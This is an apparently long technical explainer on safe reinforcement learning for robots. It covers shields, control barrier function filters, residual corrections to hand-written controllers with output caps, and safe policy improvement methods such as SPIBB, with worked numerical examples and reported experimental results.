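Even a lenient shield may let a robot enter a dead end from which it can't reach its goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) adds reaching the goal to the shield's rule, so that the shield also blocks moves into dead ends. The paper proves that the robot will then reach the goal eventually if it keeps trying every allowed action, but the proof sets no time limit. In a task where the robot had to evade pursuers, random actions reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one.

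Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk. Suppose the drone has a 2% risk of crashing each time it takes a shortcut. A shield with a 5% limit allows the shortcut every time, because the drone could always fly safely from then on. If the drone takes 20 shortcuts, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback because shields that count past risks tend to be restrictive and hard to compute.

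A shield that checks each decision separately can fail to limit the total risk. In Heck and colleagues' model of a device that manages its battery power, the total risk was supposed to stay below 1%. With such a shield, a reward-seeking policy reached a bad state with probability 47.9%, the same as with no shield.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without interfering with some policies that would have respected it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that causes an accident, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, while one that takes it in both always has an accident. When the robot is about to take the dangerous action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the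 right one. If the shield permits the action in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

The solution is to decide in advance which risks to permit. The program starts with only the safest actions and goes through a log of the policy's choices. It adds each choice to the allowed set if the worst policy that the set permits would still stay within the risk limit. In a drone model with 1,859 states and a limit of 20%, an absolute shield allowed 20.7% of a reward-seeking policy's actions, while this method allowed 65.6%. The total risk with this method was exactly 20%, compared with 24% without a shield. The absolute shield therefore blocked many more actions than the 20% limit required.

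### Correcting continuous actions

A shield can check each of four directions, but it can't check every possible acceleration. A safety filter instead calculates the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that measures how far the state x is from danger. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

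dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If h starts above zero, it can shrink towards zero but never cross it.

To apply this, engineers need a model of how the state changes, usually written as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here u is the action, f(x) describes how the state changes by itself, and g(x) describes the effect of the action. If the learned policy proposes u_L, the filter solves this problem at every step:

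minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side of the condition is dh/dt written out using the model. If u_L satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter returns the nearest action that does. Finding that action is an easy type of optimisation problem, which a small computer can solve many times a second.

For a robot that drives towards an obstacle, a suitable h is the distance d minus the braking distance v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking deceleration. The action is the acceleration a, and the condition works out as

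a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², and α is set to 1 per second. At 1.5 m from the obstacle, the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At 1 m it must slow down at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 0.5 m it must brake fully. With α set to 5, it may hold its speed until 0.7 m. A Simplex monitor that checks the same robot every 0.05 seconds and allows for the worst possible action would switch to full braking at about 0.61 m. The filter with α = 1 intervenes much earlier but more gently.

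Finding h is the hard part. Distance to the obstacle alone wouldn't work here, because a fast robot can't stop the moment the distance reaches its limit. In every safe state, the motors and brakes must be able to deliver at least one action that meets the condition. Proving this takes much the same work as finding a recoverable region. Training a network to supply a valid barrier is often difficult when the system's behaviour is uncertain or changes, as Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. The condition also assumes continuous control, so a computer that updates the action at intervals needs an extra margin.

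A predictive filter avoids the formula by planning. At each step, a program searches for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the learned one. The sequence must respect every limit and end in a known safe state, such as standing still. The robot carries out the first action and keeps the rest as a backup plan, as in Black-Box Simplex, but the filter can adjust the learned action instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

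Suppose the same robot makes a decision every half second and is 1.35 m from the obstacle. The learned policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². If the robot did that for half a second and then braked, it would travel 1.75 m before stopping, so a monitor that only accepts or rejects actions would call the fallback. A predictive filter would reduce the acceleration to about 0.5 m/s², which leaves just enough room to stop. Because the filter searches over many escape manoeuvres, it should also raise fewer false alarms than a check that uses a single fixed one, but it has to solve a larger optimisation problem at every step.

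### When the model is too large or wrong

The main objection to shields is that they need a model small enough to solve and accurate enough to trust. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with eight possible headings has 80,000 states. Adding one pedestrian who could be in any cell raises this to 800 million, and adding a second raises it to 8 trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, which is enough for one pedestrian but not for two.

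Engineers can often shrink the model because a shield needs only the features that affect safety. The drone's destination matters for its reward but not for collisions, so the shield's model can leave it out. A program can also skip the full table and check actions while the robot runs, looking only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither approach helps if the difficulty comes from the number of other road users.

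An incorrect model is more serious, because it can void the guarantee, just as it can for a Simplex fallback. But a rough model may be enough if it errs on the side of caution. Carr and colleagues show that an absolute shield needs a model of which outcomes are possible, but not of their probabilities. If the rule only forbids bad states, the model can even include outcomes that never occur, which make the shield more restrictive but not unsafe. The guarantee is lost, however, if the model omits an outcome that can occur.

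Carr and colleagues tested a shield on six grid tasks in which the robot could see only part of its surroundings. The shield kept track of every state the robot might be in and allowed an action only if it was safe in all of them. Over 5,000 training episodes, the unshielded learner broke the safety rule in 3,153 on average, and had 1,023 violations after training. The shielded learner had none in either phase. The theorem predicts zero violations when the model contains every possible outcome, so the result confirms that the method works but doesn't show how well it works when the model is wrong.

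Probabilistic shields rely on probabilities that engineers often have to estimate from data. If a robot tries an action 100 times without an accident, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 3.6%. After only ten tries without an accident, the interval extends to 31%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from such intervals instead of single estimates. The shield assumes that every probability takes the worst value in its interval, and lets the policy choose in any way that keeps the total risk within the limit even then. It does this with a risk budget that starts at the limit and that the policy divides among the possible next states. The researchers set the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, every interval contains its true value. If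 every interval does, the safety guarantee holds for the real system.

The tests used two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Shields built from single estimates often exceeded the risk limit when there were few or moderately many samples, even though the policies earned high rewards. The interval-based shields met the limit wherever the program could build them. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. With more samples, rewards under the interval-based shields rose close to those under a shield that used the true model.

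The measured safety rates come from only 15 evaluation episodes per configuration, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is better evidence than the experiments. But the proof holds only if engineers know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for each, because no number of samples can rule out an outcome that nobody has observed. The program also needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, which in practice means using a simulator.

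#### Shields that adapt while the system runs

A model can also become wrong after deployment, for example when a robot picks up a heavier load or drives onto a slippery floor. Kwon and colleagues designed a shield that updates its predictions as conditions change. A neural network supplies basic patterns of motion, and the shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of them. It recalculates the weights from the robot's recent movements, without retraining the network.

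When the robot is far from any hazard, the learned policy acts freely. Closer in, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and subtracts a safety margin based on recent prediction errors, meant to cover the error 98% of the time. It then picks at random among the highest-scoring safe actions, or takes the least bad one if none is safe. This may change the policy's choice more than a filter that makes the smallest change needed for safety would.

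The tests used two simulated robots on four tasks, with gravity, friction, mass and two other properties varying between runs. During training, these five properties took values from 0.3 to 1.7. The hardest tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, the shield kept violations low while the robots performed well. The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and total running time increased by 5% to 45%, depending on the task.

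The guarantee is weaker than that of a computed shield. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average rate of violations stays below 2% if the error margin is correctly calibrated and a safe action exists at every step. Their shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so it doesn't ensure that a safe action will exist. A fast robot could pass every check until it no longer had room to brake. Their method has been tested only in simulation.

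Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, use no model of the environment. Their method, ProSh, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the lowest future penalty the robot could achieve after each action. Penalties are given for events such as entering a hazard. The robot has a limit on its expected future penalty, and the shield checks whether the policy's mix of actions stays within it. If it doesn't, the shield blends in the action the critic rates safest, just often enough to meet the limit. For example, if the limit is 0.5, a risky action has a penalty of 1 and a safe action has none, the robot may take the risky action half the time.

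The budget limits the average cost, so ProSh can't enforce a rule such as "never hit anything". Its guarantee also depends on the critic's accuracy. In the version published in 2026 as *ProSh*, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for later costs. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20. The cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10, so a useful guarantee would require an extremely accurate critic.

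In practice, ProSh did better than this bound suggests. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two simulated running tasks, and after the first few steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. It was less reliable when robots had to reach a goal among hazards. One rival method was safe there but earned almost no reward. These results, from three training runs per task, support using ProSh to reduce violations when no model is available, but not relying on it to guarantee a minimum level of safety.

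## Learning a correction to a hand-written controller

A shield or filter adjusts a learned action to make it safer. With a residual, the hand-written controller picks the action and a neural network learns to adjust it so that the system performs better. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write the combined policy as

π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s)

where s is the state, π(s) is the controller's action and f_θ(s) is the correction from a network with parameters θ. If a delivery robot's controller chooses a speed of 0.8 m/s and the network outputs 0.3, the motors receive 1.1 m/s.

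Training changes only θ, so the controller stays as its engineers wrote it. The controller can be any program that outputs numbers, because training doesn't require calculating how changes to it would affect the result. In effect, the controller becomes part of the robot, and an output of 0.3 from the learned policy adds 0.3 to the controller's output. Standard reinforcement learning methods then work without modification.

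### Starting at the controller's level

A new network normally has random parameters, so its first corrections would be random too. Silver and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero, so the correction starts at zero in every state and the robot initially does what the controller would do. Training still has to vary the actions at random to discover better ones. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge*, a 2021 competition entry, kept this variation small at first and reports that this helped greatly.

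Many training methods also use a critic, which here estimates future reward instead of future penalties. An untrained critic gives poor estimates, and a policy that follows them can get worse even if it started out perfect. Silver and colleagues therefore hold the correction at zero while the critic learns from the controller's runs, and start training the correction once the critic's error falls below a threshold. The competition team instead waited a million steps before training the correction.

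Learning a correction usually takes less data than learning the whole task. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it finishes a long task. Random actions may never finish it, leaving the network with nothing to learn from. A hand-written controller that succeeds 15% of the time gives the network about 15 successes to learn from in the first 100 runs.

To find out whether this explains the whole benefit, Silver and colleagues trained an ordinary network, using the controller only to choose some of the actions during training. In a simple pushing task, this worked almost as well as learning a correction. In a harder task with noisy sensors, it hardly ever succeeded before about five million steps, while the correction worked well much sooner. Adjusting a controller that already performs the right sequence of movements is probably easier than learning the sequence, even with examples of success.

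### What the early experiments found

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) independently developed the same idea and tested it on a real robot arm. The arm had to slot a block between two others standing on a table without knocking them over. The hand-written controller moved the gripper to the gap but ignored how the standing blocks were turned.

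When the blocks were aligned, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials with or without the correction. When the researchers turned the blocks at random by up to 20°, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the corrected controller in 15. The network had learned to nudge the blocks into place without tipping them over. Training took about 8,000 samples, which meant roughly three hours on the robot.

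Silver and colleagues used six simulated tasks. In five of them, a robot arm had to move an object to a target, and the starting controller had a known weakness. The table gives approximate success rates.

| Task | Weakness of the controller | Controller alone | With correction | Learning from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Plans with coarse movements | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a slippery block | Expects over five times as much friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
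| Pick up and place a block | Reacts too strongly and overshoots | 50% | 100% | 100%, with about ten times as much data |
| Drag a block with a hook | Cannot cope with noisy position readings | 15% | 80% | Almost never |
| Drag varied objects over bumps | Expects a cube and a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% | No better than chance |

In the sixth task, the starting controller used a learned model to plan its movements, and the correction improved on it. Learning a correction took less data than learning from scratch in every task, though in the two pushing tasks learning from scratch eventually did just as well. The starting controller helped most in the hook tasks, which learning from scratch could not solve.

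A correction can also make up for a controller's simplified physics. In *Continuous Versatile Jumping Using Learned Action Residuals* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023), a hand-written jumping controller for a four-legged robot treats the body as a single point, so it ignores how the body tilts in the air. The controller completed every jump in simulation without falling, but on the real robot it succeeded in one of five forward jumps and none of five backward jumps. With a correction trained in simulation, the robot succeeded in all five forward jumps and four of the five backward jumps. Training a network to control the motors directly took about ten times as many episodes as training the correction and produced a worse policy.

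### From hand-written controllers to copied ones

Many later methods correct a learned policy instead of a hand-written controller. Engineers or operators first record demonstrations of a task, and a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions, which is called behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning then trains a second network to correct the first.

*Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2021) argues that people can often demonstrate a task more easily than write a controller for it. A hand-written controller usually needs exact object positions, while a policy that imitates demonstrations can work from camera images. The paper still recommends a conventional controller when there are few demonstrations and the system can measure positions accurately.

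Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained corrections directly on a real wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. The policy copied from about 1,000 demonstrations picked up a small woolly ball and put it in a box 14% of the time. After 134 practice runs, or about 15 minutes of robot movement, the robot succeeded 64% of the time with the correction. On a task of passing a package from hand to hand, success rose from 23% to 64% after 76 minutes. The robot also had separate force limits and a program that kept it from hitting itself.

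More recent work applies the method to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *VLaRL* (2026) keeps such a model fixed and trains a correction for it in simulation. Hand-written bases are still in use, and *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) notes that most residual reinforcement learning methods build on pre-designed control laws or demonstrated trajectories.

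Hand-written controllers remain useful when most of a task is well understood and the main difficulty is confined to a small part of it. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion*, Liu, Patamia and colleagues (2026) had a robot put a book into a narrow gap on a shelf. The controller had the gap's location and could line the book up with it, but often got stuck when the book touched neighbouring books. A network learned small corrections to the controller's actions and when to let go of the book.

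In simulation, with 3 mm of clearance, the controller alone succeeded in 27% of tests and the corrected controller in 93%. A network trained without the controller never succeeded. On a real robot, the correction raised success from 8 to 19 of 30 trials. The corrected controller probably did worse on the real robot than in simulation partly because real neighbouring books move and bend, whereas the simulated ones were fixed.

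*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added a learned correction to a walking controller for a 25 kg humanoid. The controller used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short movement using a physics model and carries out the first part before planning again. In simulation, the correction increased the range of forward speeds the robot could follow by about 78%. It also let the robot walk on uneven ground, despite being trained only on flat ground. With the controller alone, the robot fell almost at once on uneven ground. The researchers limited tests on the real robot to avoid damaging it.

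A network trained without the walking controller followed a similar range of speeds, but it made the robot tap its feet rapidly and glide across the floor, which probably relied on errors in the simulator. With the controller underneath, the robot took ordinary steps. Learning the correction also required fewer training samples, but each sample took longer because the computer had to solve the planning problem every time. The same number of training updates took three to four hours instead of about 30 minutes.

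These results support writing the base controller by hand when geometry or physics describes most of the task, and training it to imitate demonstrations when the robot has to work mainly from images. But if the base is a network trained on demonstrations, setting the correction to zero means falling back on another policy that nobody can read or easily verify.

### Other ways to start from a controller

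A network can first learn to imitate the hand-written controller and then continue training by itself. Its parameters must preserve the old behaviour while changing to improve it. Alakuijala and colleagues tried this on simulated tasks, three of which used demonstrations from a hand-written script. When they retrained the whole network, success fell to nearly zero because the untrained critic shared the image-processing layers, and its early updates destroyed what those layers had learned.

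Keeping the image layers fixed prevented the collapse, but learning was slower than with a separate correction and needed larger random actions. In a cube-picking task, retraining raised success from 30% to 51% at best. A better critic might have helped, so these results do not show that imitation is always a poor starting point.

The controller can also act for only the first part of each run, as in Jump-Start RL. In a 100-step task, the controller might act for the first 90 steps, so that the network has to learn only the last 10. Once the network finishes the task often enough, the controller acts for 80 steps, then 70, until the network does the whole task. This works even when actions can't be added together, such as "open" and "close", but the controller must be able to make progress towards the goal, so one that can only brake wouldn't help.

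Engineers can also use the controller only to collect early experience. Alakuijala and colleagues mention QT-Opt, a robotic grasping system that used a hand-coded controller this way. In all three arrangements, the finished network runs alone. Engineers can keep the controller as a separate fallback, but using it in training doesn't guarantee anything about what the network will do.

### Why a good start is not a floor

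Adding the controller's action at every step does not provide a guarantee either, because a network without a limit on its output can cancel that action. If the controller brakes at 1 m/s² and the correction is +2 m/s², the robot accelerates at 1 m/s². Training may favour such a correction if it raises the average return, even if it causes crashes in a few states. Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed controller can keep the robot's own movement stable if the learned term is ignored, but their argument does not apply once the correction is added.

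Performance can fall below the starting level during training. Silver and colleagues saw success drop early in several tasks before it recovered, even though the learned correction started at zero and they trained the critic first. This matters little in a simulator, but a robot learning on a real pavement would perform worse than its hand-written controller for a while.

Better average performance can also hide new failures. In the book experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the controller with and without the correction, once each under 30 conditions. The controller alone succeeded in eight, and the corrected controller failed in two of those eight. Chance may explain those two failures, since repeated trials can turn out differently, but the correction did not guarantee success wherever the controller alone had succeeded.

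### When a cap preserves a guarantee

Engineers can limit how far the network may change each action. *Elastra* (2026), a simulation framework for elastic bodies, uses

δ = s · tanh(a)

where a is the network's output, δ is the correction and s is the limit. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the correction always stays between −s and s. Multiplying the output by a small number is not enough. Jeon and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.1, but a network can make up for that by producing an output ten times as large.

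A cap preserves a safety guarantee if the controller's safety proof allows for the largest correction in the worst direction. Suppose the delivery robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at 1 m/s, with a separate limiter that prevents it from going faster. The controller brakes at 1 m/s², which stops the robot in 0.5 m. If the correction can change the acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s², the robot always brakes at 0.8 m/s² or more, and it stops within

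1² / (2 × 0.8) = 0.625 m

If the controller starts braking 0.7 m from the obstacle, the robot stops in time whatever the network outputs. Like the Simplex guarantee, this guarantee does not depend on how training went. It reduces performance somewhat, because the robot has to start braking earlier than it would without a correction.

If the controller starts braking only when the obstacle is 0.5 m away, it has no margin, and even a tiny correction can cause a collision. If the correction is capped at 0.01 m/s², or 1% of the full deceleration, the robot may brake at only 0.99 m/s² and hit the obstacle at 0.1 m/s. With a cap of 0.2 m/s², it could hit the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s. How small the correction must be depends on the margin in the controller's proof.

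Small corrections can also add up. Suppose the robot is waiting 10 cm from the edge of a road, and the controller sets its speed to zero. A correction capped at 1 cm/s can move it into the road in 10 seconds. A cap of 1 mm/s only delays this to 100 seconds. If the robot may have to wait indefinitely, no cap above zero is safe with this controller.

The book robot's cap had a similar weakness. A full correction could move the book 1 mm sideways at each step. A centred book had 1.5 mm of clearance on each side, so two full corrections in the same direction would bring it into contact with a neighbour unless the controller moved it back. The network also decided when to release the book, and a limit on movement could not stop it from letting go too early.

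A tighter cap on the correction makes a guarantee easier to keep but can rule out the best actions. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) drops the cap for the latter reason. Its network takes the base policy's proposed action as input but can choose a very different one. This is reasonable when the base policy is poor and has no guarantee to preserve, but with a verified braking controller, it would give up the guarantee that the cap is meant to protect.

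Some methods restrict the correction in other ways. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes an attempt to keep a controller's guarantees by allowing only linear corrections, but this greatly limits how much the corrections can improve the controller. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts with a certified safe controller and a correction of zero, then adjusts the network during training to preserve safety. It also switches off the correction near the target state.

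*CereVLA* (2026) checks corrections while the robot runs. A separate module predicts the results of the original and corrected actions, then keeps or drops the correction. Dropping it returns the robot to the original policy, but this guarantees safety only in states from which that policy can recover.

Engineers could also put a safety filter after the sum, though the filter may then have to intervene often. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes earlier work in which a shield was active up to about 70% of the time on robot arms with many joints.

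### When the controller resists the correction

Feedback can stop small corrections from adding up. Suppose the waiting robot's controller measures how far the robot has moved from its spot and drives it back at half that distance per second. If the robot is 2 cm too far forward, the controller drives it back at 1 cm/s, which cancels the largest correction the network can make. The robot never gets more than 2 cm from its spot, so it stays out of the road, provided its position measurements are correct.

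The same feedback can prevent the network from learning something useful. Perhaps the robot would see traffic better if it waited 5 cm further forward. To hold it there, the network would need a constant correction of 2.5 cm/s, which exceeds the cap. Many industrial controllers also respond to accumulated error, so they push harder the longer the robot is away from its spot. Such a controller would eventually cancel any constant correction.

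In *Residual Feedback Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks with Uncertainty*, Ranjbar (2021) identifies this as a limit of ordinary residual learning and has the network modify the controller's feedback signals as well as its output. For the waiting robot, the network could subtract 5 cm from the measured position. The controller would then hold the robot 5 cm further forward without a constant push.

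This gives the network more influence, so the safety calculation has to include it. If the network may shift the measured position by up to 5 cm and also add up to 1 cm/s to the speed, the robot can end up 7 cm from its original spot, which is still safe because the road is 10 cm away. Without a limit on the shift, the controller could drive the robot into the road while the altered measurements showed it standing in the right place.

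## Departing from a baseline policy only where the data support it

A company that has run its delivery robots on a hand-written controller for a year probably has a log of each state, the action the controller took, the reward and the next state. A program can train a new policy on that log without moving a robot. The danger is that the log may contain few examples of the actions the new policy prefers, so estimates of its performance could be badly wrong. Safe policy improvement is a family of methods that train on recorded data and guarantee that the result will probably do about as well as the old controller, or better. The old controller becomes the baseline policy π_b, and the new policy π has to satisfy

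Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ρ is a policy's average return in the real environment, ζ is the loss that engineers will tolerate and δ is the chance of failure they accept. If both are 0.1, there is at most a 10% chance that the new policy's average return is more than 0.1 below the baseline's. "Safe" refers here to return, not to accidents. Handing back the baseline unchanged always satisfies the condition, so a useful method also has to find improvements.

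### Judging a whole policy or one state at a time

The most direct approach is to train a complete new policy, estimate its return cautiously and deploy it only if the estimate exceeds the baseline's return. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a version of this in 2015, called high-confidence policy improvement. It gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the baseline took an action with probability 0.3 and the new policy would take it with probability 0.9, that step multiplies the run's weight by 3. Ten such steps multiply it by 59,049, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. This approach needs no model of the environment, but *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that the data it requires can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

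Accepting or rejecting a whole policy can also discard a clear improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example, adapted here to a robot. On the first half of a trip, the data show clearly that the new policy's route earns 1 more than the baseline's. On the second half, both policies cross the same square, and the data don't show whether this earns +10 or −10. The new policy therefore returns 11 or −9, and the baseline 10 or −10. A test that compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, although the new policy is better by 1 either way.

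Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within each possible world. They find each candidate policy's smallest advantage over the baseline in any of these worlds, then choose the policy for which that smallest advantage is largest. Such a policy can follow the baseline in states where the data are poor and depart from it elsewhere. Sometimes it has to pick actions at random. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first possible world and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but tossing a coin between them gains ½ on average in both worlds.

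Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known program can do it quickly for every large problem. Petrik and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known exactly. They tested it on trading electricity with a battery, where the physics is well understood and only the movement between ten price levels had to be estimated from data. The shortcut gave the best results in most cases, though each figure averages only five runs. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action at least some of the time, the shortcut treats all the estimates as exact and offers no protection against errors in them.

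### How SPIBB uses counts

Laroche and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The program counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If the count is below a threshold N∧, chosen by engineers, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. In each state, the program gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those whose counts meet the threshold. Changing the policy in one state alters the value of reaching it from others, so the program repeats the calculation until nothing changes.

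Suppose a delivery robot makes two choices per trip. At a junction it takes the street, the park or an alley. All three lead to the same building, where it takes the lift or the ramp. The log holds 100 trips and the threshold is 20.

| State | Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated reward | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Street | 60% | 62 | 6 | 0% |
| Junction | Park | 30% | 29 | 7 | 90% |
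| Junction | Alley | 10% | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| Entrance | Lift | 90% | 91 | 3 | 90% |
| Entrance | Ramp | 10% | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Ordinary training on this log would always send the robot down the alley, because nine trips there went well. If those trips were lucky and the alley's true average is 2, the robot would earn 2 at the junction, compared with 5.9 under the baseline and 6.5 under SPIBB. SPIBB uses the alley exactly as often as the baseline does, so an error in the alley's estimate affects both policies equally. SPIBB's advantage of 0.6 therefore depends only on the two well-recorded routes.

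SPIBB changes nothing at the entrance because it can move probability only between actions with enough records, and the lift is the only such action there. A variant lets poorly recorded actions lose probability but not gain any, so it would stop using the ramp, which looks worse than the lift. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this variant, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments, and was even safer.

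Hand-written controllers often pick the same action every time in a given state. The log then contains one action per state, every alternative has a count of zero, and SPIBB returns the old controller. To learn anything, the company has to let the controller vary its actions sometimes or collect some of the data with another policy. The proof, however, assumes that the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used data from random actions instead, SPIBB still improved on the baseline, but it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer recorded runs and a threshold of 10 or less.

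The program also needs the baseline's action probabilities. For a hand-written controller, they are in the code, but if the baseline is a group of human operators, the program has to estimate them from the log. In the example, it would estimate the street's probability as 62% instead of 60%. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that a safety bound still holds for SPIBB with such estimates when there are finitely many states and actions.

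### How much data the guarantee demands

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy π falls short of the baseline by no more than

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − ρ(π, M̂) + ρ(π_b, M̂)

V_max is the largest possible size of the return, and γ is the discount factor. |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and M̂ is the model that the program estimates from the data. The last two terms subtract the improvement this model predicts, so a large predicted gain reduces ζ. In the proof, the term 2^|X| accounts for errors in every combination of next states that an action might lead to.

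The paper's smallest test task has 25 states, four actions, returns between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.95. With δ = 0.1, the logarithm in the formula is 24.9. At a threshold of 20 records, which the paper uses in one experiment, the first part of the formula is about 126. A policy in this task cannot lose more than 1, so the guarantee rules out no possible loss. Reducing the first part to 0.1 would take about 32 million records of every state-action pair that SPIBB is free to change, and halving it again would take four times as many.

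Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, tightened the bound without changing the algorithm. Their proof replaces each action with many possible outcomes by a chain of two-outcome steps. This removes the 2^|X| term, so the required data grow with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. With four actions and the same settings, their formula cuts the requirement from 100 million to 21 million records per pair for 100 states, and from 900 million to 27 million for 1,000 states. A second refinement lowers the requirement further, but it is still over 10 million for 100 states, which they call infeasible in practice.

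Knowledge about the environment can help more. If a robot's wheels slip with the same unknown probability in 40 places, ten records from each place amount to 400 records of one event. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records this way and remove actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy, whatever the probabilities are. They report that these techniques improve data efficiency by several orders of magnitude. But the engineers have to be right about which places share a probability, because pooling would hide a higher chance of slipping at one icier place.

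In practice, researchers choose the threshold by experiment, often between 3 and 20, where ζ is no longer meaningful. The evidence for SPIBB at those thresholds therefore comes from test results rather than the theorem.

### Average results and the worst runs

In the 25-state task, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid and moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues generated a random data set, trained a policy with each method and measured its true performance. They report the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1%.

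Ordinary training beat the baseline on average, but in its worst 1% of runs it did far worse, at times even with very large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice, and a lucky result made a bad action look excellent. A rival method that penalises rarely recorded actions matched the SPIBB variant on average, but it worked well only at one setting of its penalty, and it too produced some very poor policies from small data sets. A third method planned for the worst case everywhere, and the robot learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful, and ignore the goal.

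The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The original version did slightly worse and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and ten recorded runs. Raising the threshold to 20 made both more cautious, but they still came close to the best possible score with enough data.

The value of this caution depends on how good the baseline is. On randomly generated tasks with a poor baseline, ordinary training did better than SPIBB on small data sets, both on average and in the worst runs, because almost any change was an improvement. With a baseline close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. A company with a good hand-written controller therefore has more reason to use SPIBB than one whose controller barely works.

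Counting is harder when states are continuous, since a robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states as partial matches and trained a neural network. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, ordinary training produced policies that were clearly worse than the baseline even on average. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average at any threshold of 1 or more, and on its worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem doesn't cover these approximate counts, and the distance measure that worked for a helicopter may not suit camera images.

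*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks that learn while they act. Its algorithm keeps each update close to the current policy, and on 57 Atari games it matched or beat strong standard methods. The guarantee for each policy is relative to the one before it, so a hand-written controller sets the minimum performance only if training starts from that controller.

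### Adding a shield

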